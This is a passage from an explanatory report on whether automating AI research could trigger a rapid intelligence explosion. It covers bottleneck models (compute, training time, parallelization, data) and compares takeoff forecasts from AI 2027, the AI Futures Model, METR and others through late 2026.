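A self-sustaining loop might also improve some abilities much more than others. Finding better algorithms requires skills such as coding, mathematics and running experiments, and a computer can check much of that work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at these skills while its other abilities improve slowly, perhaps for lack of data. Superintelligence requires a much broader range of abilities, so it could arrive long after AI research had greatly accelerated. But the other abilities would catch up quickly if that research produced a way for AI to learn new tasks from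 very few examples.

### How long it would take to notice

An acceleration may be hard to tell from ordinary progress, and the longer people take to recognise it, the less time they have to respond. Li and colleagues study this problem with a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random moments, but more often as software gets better. An observer has to decide whether the rate of improvements is constant or increasing.

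Their formula gives the number of improvements the observer has to see. If each improvement makes software 1% better, and the observer accepts a 5% chance of being wrong either way, that number is about 130. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, those improvements would take six to seven of the roughly 17 months before the equation breaks down, and progress would by then be about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. If each improvement were 10%, the observer would need about 29, which would take about 11 of the 17 months.

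These are best cases, because the observer in the calculation sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly what the original rate was and how much each improvement should raise it. In practice, outsiders see a new model every few weeks or months, and companies keep many of the improvements behind it secret.

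## What could hold the loop back: computing power, training time and data

The growth equation includes only research labour. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, time for training runs to finish, and training data. A shortage of any of these could keep progress from accelerating even if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson's Forethought analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, identifies fixed computing power and training time as the main obstacles. Tadepalli left the computing power for experiments and training out of the model, so the 49% of simulations that met both conditions did so without that limit.

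### Computing power for experiments

If a company's AI workforce grows a thousandfold while its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. This matters a lot if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, but less if careful thought can replace experiments, for example by picking out the few worth running.

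Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one replaces the other. They combine research computing power K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. The table shows what the formula implies when K is fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

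| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.893 | 7 times | About 325 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. A software explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. But if σ is only just below 1, the ceiling can be very high, and a company could speed up its research enormously before reaching it.

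The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing got cheaper relative to salaries, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024. If computing power per employee rises by a larger percentage than the relative price of labour, σ is above 1.

Measured in raw computation, σ came out at 2.58, so labour and computing power replace each other easily. The other version of the model counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs:

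E = x × (research computing power) / (training computing power)

The factor x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of the largest run is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

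Companies' purchases of computing power support opposite conclusions because training runs grew so quickly. Each unit of computation became much cheaper, but the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Companies may have bought the computing power because it was a cheap replacement for researchers' time, or because they needed it to keep running the same number of useful experiments. Which explanation is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

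Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year. In the frontier version, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The raw version uses better data, but pricing computing power differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.893. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, although this one falls on the other side of the threshold.

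One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can get better at extrapolating from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small runs already work and that more research could plausibly improve them, though researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ratio x of full-size runs to experimental runs affects whether an explosion happens only if it rises. If AI researchers learned to predict from runs a ten-thousandth of full size instead of a thousandth, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

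Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company that can run an AI as good as the best human researchers, at 50 times human speed, on about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. Tests on fairly capable models would then need very little computing power. But the same algorithms also make the largest training run more powerful, so the company can run no more experiments at the frontier than before. It can instead run many small experiments on models that used to be at the frontier. How much those help depends, again, on whether the lessons carry over to larger models.

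### The length of each round

In the growth equation, better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to finish the research, and often train a new model, before the improvement can help. In August 2026, Ord worked out how this delay, called the generation time, changes the mathematics of an explosion.

If Tᵢ is the length of round i, the first n rounds take

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

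For capability to become infinite by a fixed date, infinitely many rounds must fit before that date, so the total time they take must be finite. The total improvement must also grow without limit, but each improvement can be small, and they can even shrink from one round to the next. The table compares three loops whose first round takes three months.

| Loop | Length of successive rounds, in months | Rounds finished after a year | Can capability become infinite by a fixed date? |
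|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 4 | No |
| Shrinking slowly | 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 … | 30 | No |
| Halving | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 … | No limit, all within six months | Yes |

The fixed loop can still be very fast. If capability doubles in every round, it grows 16-fold in a year, and if each round multiplies it by more than the last, growth is faster than exponential. But capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. It doesn't in the slowly shrinking loop either, because the length of each round approaches zero too slowly.

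The slowly shrinking loop and the halving loop are identical for the first two rounds. Ord concludes that confirming or ruling out such an explosion from limited data requires strong assumptions about how the process will continue.

Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, is different from doubling time, the time software takes to become twice as good. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation ends with software doubling about every two weeks. If each round still took three months, it would have to make software about 90 times better to keep up that pace. The calculation therefore requires either much shorter rounds or very large gains from each one.

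Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but improvements to pretraining take months to have an effect, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The very short loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same.

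Ord considers the following path quite plausible. AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter. If each one still improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than today's. Later it slows and levels off, perhaps because chips, training data or neural networks themselves have reached their limits.

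This argument concerns the shape of the curve and doesn't estimate how short a round could become. It also removes less danger than it might seem to, because few people expected a literal infinity and superintelligence doesn't require one. Ord points out that steady progress at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of advances into each year without any acceleration. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

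### Retraining from scratch

Pretraining is probably the hardest part of the loop to shorten. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two quite different estimates of how this would affect an intelligence explosion.

The milder one comes from the following argument. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

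The delay is proportionally larger when acceleration would otherwise be rapid. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of software, retraining would mean it took two. Chan and colleagues' values imply about 2.6 doublings, and adding one for training would stretch their 17 months to roughly 23.

For the other estimate, Forethought simulated a company that has just automated all its AI research and whose software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Without retraining, every discovery takes effect immediately. With retraining, half of the computing power goes into continuously training the next model. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the simulation. Initial progress is also faster in the lower rows.

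| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. This differs from the 20% figure mostly because the starting points differ. Under the simple argument's assumptions, companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when full automation arrives. In the simulation, training still takes over three months at that point. A sudden breakthrough would therefore leave people more time afterwards than the same breakthrough at the end of a gradual build-up, though they would have had less warning.

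Forethought calls this a rough research note and is less confident in it than in its other work. In its models, training runs can shrink without limit, which Ord considers unrealistic. Forethought also assumes a company can always use efficiency gains to finish a run sooner. If some steps have to wait for others, retraining could cause a much longer delay.

In other ways the estimates are too pessimistic. The simulation leaves out the ways companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, through further training, better tools and cheaper ways to run it. Chan and colleagues list these as possible ways around the problem, but say it is unclear how much they can help.

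### Why more researchers cannot always save time

A company with 20 million AI researchers might try to make up for slow rounds by doing more in each one. The growth equation puts no limit on this, because every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, the way doubling the number of factories can double the number of cars, because two teams may make the same discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful parts and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However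 many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

In this model, useful research effort is the smaller of two amounts, the research labour available and the labour that current tools can coordinate. If a company had 20 million AI researchers but could keep only 200,000 of them usefully busy at once, the other 99% would add nothing until its tools improved.

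If the tools keep up with the growing workforce, the usual growth equation still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology it is working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than that technology, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

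Some of the delay comes from computing itself, because many calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or other technical advances. It is also impossible to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter in a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models.

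The rest of the delay comes from coordinating the work. AI researchers have advantages here, because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know and can share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Research could also speed up without adding researchers, for example if each AI got smarter or if companies trained copies to think differently from one another. Copies of a model currently share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

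Nobody has measured how many agents can currently work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat one another's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises.

### Data and contact with the world

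AI research suits automation partly because an agent can change some code, run it and soon see whether it helped, while most other work gives slower feedback. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In a field such as biology, where a computer can't simply check the answers, progress may have to wait for experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

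Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not produce a system that excels in areas where nobody has a clear way to score its output. AI software could then become far more efficient while remaining worse than people at some kinds of thinking. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness as a warning sign, because even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, which is still some way from superintelligence.

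*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the disagreement about this into two parts. One is sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. The other is how often a field requires trial and error in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. The report describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

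Suppose a company wants an AI to learn to run a kind of project whose results take six months to come in. If the AI needs ten attempts, one after another, learning takes five years. If AI research produced a system that could learn from two attempts, it would take one year. But no improvement in learning would get the first result back in less than six months.

Some participants thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things too. Companies can avoid some of the waiting, which supports their view. Robots already learn many tasks in simulation, and materials scientists have begun to build laboratories that run experiments automatically. Other participants expected companies to need large amounts of "last-mile" data from each new field, because AI companies have excellent records of their own research but much less information about how other organisations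 work.

The case for a delay is stronger for effects on the physical world than for cognitive ability. An AI could be much better than any biologist at designing experiments and still have to wait for the cells to grow. The definition of superintelligence requires only the cognitive ability. But if good judgement in a field can come only from seeing the results of many decisions, waiting for those results would also delay superintelligence. Toner and colleagues suggest that governments could use such a lag to respond, though companies might not tell them that it had begun.

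### Tasks that stay with people

A few tasks that AI can't do could slow the whole loop, as Amdahl's law implies. But AI may keep taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough to prevent this, a possibility that Tadepalli's capability condition also captures. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in a model of the whole economy.

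Their model drops the assumption that the stock of chips is fixed. Better software helps researchers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve both. Money creates another feedback loop, because automation raises output and companies can spend the extra income on more chips and research. A software feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can accelerate when combined with the chip and money loops.

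Hardware research matters a great deal in this model because its returns have historically diminished much more slowly than those of other fields. According to the economists' summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough to bring on explosive growth.

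That figure is so low because the basic model lets extra work on some tasks make up for a shortage of work on others. If AI does 13% of the tasks and the amount of AI labour rises a hundredfold, output grows by a factor of 1.8. Each further hundredfold increase has the same effect. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 instead of 1, the first hundredfold increase would raise output by about 15%, and the second would add almost nothing.

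Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks so fast that no bottleneck lasts. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will hold back the rest, so the result shows only that explosive growth is possible.

In a simple calibration where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, growth becomes infinite within six years. This leaves out the bottlenecks, and the model is continuous, while real chips take a long time to design and manufacture and new factories take years to build. Close to the threshold, the same model can take many decades to reach that point. The linked loops make it more likely that progress would eventually accelerate, but the hardware part is too slow to add much in the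 first year or two after AI automates software research.

### Why the experts remain divided

Among participants in the CSET workshop who held strong views, one group expected rapid automation leading to superintelligence, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how research works.

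Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures. In two of them, AI does a growing share of the research and makes it ever more productive, but they differ on whether the gains compound or fizzle out. In a third, based on Amdahl's law, AI never learns certain tasks, so overall progress stays manageable. In the last, an "expanding pie", every advance creates new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central to progress even though it may be very fast.

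People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence for the other view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited general intelligence. Those who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer and predicted that the problem would soon disappear. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see it accelerating. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so finishing them sooner only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

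Some observations would still favour one view over another. If people inside AI companies keep having to take on new kinds of work that agents can't do, the expanding pie view looks right. If models need less and less data to learn unfamiliar tasks as companies automate their research, a long lag in other fields becomes less likely. Toner and colleagues also suggest comparing how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. Whatever it said publicly, a company that gave most of its computing power to AI-designed experiments would be showing considerable trust in AI's judgement.

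They also propose tracking how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to coming up with ideas, and finally to setting the direction of research. By late 2026, agents were doing much of the work in the first two stages but were still weak in the last two. The time between stages gives some indication of when AI might reach the final one, but the workshop knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Clear evidence about those may appear only shortly before AI can do all of the research.

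## Forecasts that turn research automation into dates

To put a date on superintelligence, forecasters have to choose numbers for the things these experts dispute. They start with the date by which they expect AI to do all the coding at a leading company, then add the calendar time to each later milestone. They calculate that time by dividing the time people alone would need by a progress multiplier.

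### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that can do almost everything, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the takeoff forecast behind the scenario. They took the March 2027 date as given, assumed no growth in the computing power used for training, and estimated the time between four milestones:

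- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 of these agents for every human researcher it has.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that person is of the median one, by a factor of two.
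- Superintelligence has a lead of that size over the best professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

| Stretch | Time people alone would need (median and 80% interval) | Progress multiplier at start and end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
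| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The multiplier rises exponentially over each stretch. If people alone would need L years and the multiplier climbs from a to b, the calendar time is

T = L × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the middle stretch, this gives 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.3, or 0.3 years. It gives 0.16 years for the last stretch and 0.4 years for the first. The 15% chance of no delay in the first stretch lowers its median to 0.3 years.

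The simulation's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder. That gap is longer than the sum of the medians for its three stretches because each stretch has a small chance of taking extremely long. The 80% interval ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

Most of the inputs are guesses. For the first stretch, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing and a 25% chance that it would need new training tasks, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 60% chance that it would need much more expensive training or a scientific advance, either of which would take people about five years.

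They derived the second stretch by assuming that each doubling of total research effort improves AI by the same factor. Suppose people need 10 years of work to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best researcher. Total effort has then grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by half and then by half again, to nearly 34 years, which takes another 19 years of work. If the first gap had taken 10 years instead of 5, the second would have taken 60.

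The estimates of how much AI would speed up research are also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. Most of the research speedup would come from using computing power better, for example by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping failed runs early. When they applied the same method to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, rejected it as too high, and settled on 25. That was close to the results of two other methods based on small surveys. In one of the surveys, eight current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median estimate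 was 6.25 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted professional forecasters, who expected slower progress, with median estimates of 0.55 years for the first stretch and one year for the second.

### How much depends on the multipliers

The medians for the three stretches add up to 118 years of work at human pace. The table shows how long that work would take if the multiplier rose as in the forecast but stopped at some ceiling. Its figures are new calculations from the published medians, so they leave out the long tails.

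| Highest multiplier reached | Calendar time for 118 human-paced years |
|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 118 years |
| 5 | 24 years |
| 10 | 12 years |
| 25 | 5 years |
| 100 | 1.7 years |
| 2,000 (as forecast) | 0.9 years |

The very large multipliers, which people doubt most, hardly affect the forecast date. Lowering the ceiling on the multiplier from 2,000 to 100 adds about ten months, while lowering it from 25 to 10 adds seven years.

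Critics have called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a version of this objection in which AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, so research can never go more than ten times faster. If that were right, their one-year estimate would become about twelve years.

They reply that the law limits how quickly researchers can get through a fixed list of steps, but a better researcher needs fewer steps. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. An AI that chose much more informative experiments could still more than double the pace of progress, because the company would learn more from each one.

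This answers the objection in principle. How well it does so in practice depends on how much better than people an AI could get at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the limit is at least 1,000 times better than the best human. They point out that the best researchers are far ahead of the median ones, and that the differences show no sign of levelling off at the top. But nobody has data from beyond the human range, and choosing what to work on is still one of agents' weakest skills.

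Some defenders of the forecast argue that Amdahl's law could even favour AI. If people would need a century to reach superintelligence, that may be because they are very bad at some part of the work, and AI might be good at that part. If that part took 95 of the 100 years and AI could do it almost immediately, research would go 20 times faster even if AI didn't help with the rest.

Critics counter that AI will also have weak spots. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no better than people at ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster. But even at 100 times faster, the table gives less than two years. To rule out a fast takeoff, critics need to show that the activities AI can't speed up make up about a tenth of the work, and that better choices can't reduce the amount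 of that work.

The definitions of the milestones also limit the objection. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best person at every part of the job, so once one exists, no task has to wait for a human. Critics can still argue that reaching this milestone would take people much longer than four years, or that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the AI down.

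### What the AI Futures Model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the forecasters' separate forecasts with a single simulation. The simulation extrapolates METR's time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" will be able to replace a company's entire coding staff. It then models how quickly AI's research taste improves while the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

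With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it reaches the milestone | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |
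| Other updated estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |

The first change partly corrected a mistake. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the output of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as new ideas got harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. The forecasters said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. Since such changes to the model could move the forecast date by five years, the date was never precise to within a year or two.

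The forecast takeoff also became slower. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. With the new median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so progress would need more chips to keep accelerating. Better taste alone was enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of the simulations. After adjusting for factors the model left out, such as AI's effect on chip production, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three.

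### Why the dates moved back in 2026

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder than the one above it, so the change in November was larger than it looks.

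Coding agents were the main reason for the first revision. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's new tasks and newly released models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one.

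In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the forecasters' original scenario. If that continued, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the forecasters put the pace at 70% to 90%.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two ways to predict when an automated coder will arrive, neither of which relies on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The first extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. They preferred the second, which extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

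The uplift method assumes that the gain (the uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. A doubling time of about 3.5 months, inferred from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to late 2027.

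All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. The August version also allowed for the time a company needs to retrain its models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely, but the dates moved only slightly overall.

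The larger change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028.

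They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researchers' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

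The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. The last method includes it, and its date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the speed-up then grows more slowly from May to November than in a typical simulation that fits only the November figure.

A shared weakness of these methods is that most of the new evidence comes from one company. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's view that AI causes about 80% of it is also a guess. If the acceleration were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would probably not have been far from the model's prediction. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations,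 and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts are slightly too aggressive. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He attributes much of the November change to people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

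### Other models of the same period

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date using a model with fewer guesses. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time. One of those 33 sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder, and according to METR, changing it alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That is a good reason to distrust any single date from the larger model. But the simpler model dates from February, so it also predates the evidence that changed so many minds in November.

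In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens after AI automates AI research, but not when that will occur. They start from past efficiency gains and adjust these upwards because better algorithms also make new abilities possible. The AI Futures Project instead models research taste, which it expects to drive any explosion, and includes growth in the stock of chips.

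Davidson expected a smaller speedup than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that Davidson, in unpublished work, gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Their own median forecast was 114 years of progress at the human pace in the nine months after a superhuman AI researcher is developed.

The gap is smaller than it looks from those numbers because the two forecasts use different kinds of year. Davidson's normal year includes rapid growth in computing power. In the other forecast, people work with a fixed stock of chips and find new ideas increasingly hard to find, so they achieve much less in a late year than in an early one.

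Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed with Davidson about r, the returns to research effort. Their median implied an r of about 4, while his latest estimate was 1.2. They argued that efficiency gains don't capture the value of abilities that older methods could never have reached. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson had doubled his estimate to allow for such abilities, but they thought that wasn't enough.

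The December 2025 model moved the forecasters closer to Davidson's caution, because in its median case better research taste could not sustain an acceleration. The November evidence then moved them back towards a fast takeoff. But that evidence concerns how much AI speeds up research while people still do some of it, and is much weaker evidence about r after they have stopped.

### Dates from companies and individuals

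Some of the best-known dates come from people who have published no such calculation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a date that reflects the company's plans more than its chances of success. Jack Clark of Anthropic has given a 60% chance, as a personal judgement, that AI will be building its own successor by the end of 2028. That milestone is the strongest form of an amplification scheme.

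In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", a much lower bar than superintelligence, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The AI Futures Project notes that since 2001 he has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and lists him among the pioneers of a method that compares the growth of computing power with the needs of the human brain. That method doesn't require AI to speed up research.

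Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher credits the company for making a prediction but considers it unlikely to come true. The post also criticizes Anthropic for defining its milestone too loosely and for making no intermediate predictions that would have let outsiders check its progress sooner.

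| Statement | Date | Based on a model of AI speeding up research? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Partly |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds | Yes, a simple extrapolation |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated in about 2032 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No, a company goal |
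| Clark | 60% for AI building its successor by the end of 2028 | No, a personal estimate |
| Legg, November 2026 | 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | No, a personal estimate |

Cotra calls the extrapolation in the second row naive, and it is conditional on the speed-up feeding on itself.

The many forecasts of dates between 2027 and 2028 cover different milestones, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The forecasters also follow one another's work, so the similar dates don't show that several independent methods agree. An older method that ignores research automation gives a later date. In December 2025, leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and rising about fourfold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that if that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

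Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, so its dates for 2027 do not account for any decision by companies or governments to slow down.

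## Whether safety work and public decisions speed up as well

How much people can prepare before any of these dates depends on whether their preparation speeds up too. If AI progress became ten times faster, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, a year's worth of it would take about five weeks. Safety researchers still working at today's speed would have only those five weeks to study systems they would otherwise have studied for a year. If AI also made their work ten times faster, they could get much more of that year's research done.

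If AI progress runs m times faster and safety research s times faster, the amount of safety work done per year's worth of AI progress at today's pace changes by a factor of s/m. Suppose m is 10, and AI speeds up four-fifths of safety research tenfold but can't help with the rest. By Amdahl's law, s is then about 3.6. A hundred safety researchers would do the equivalent of about 36 person-years of work for each year's worth of progress, instead of 100.

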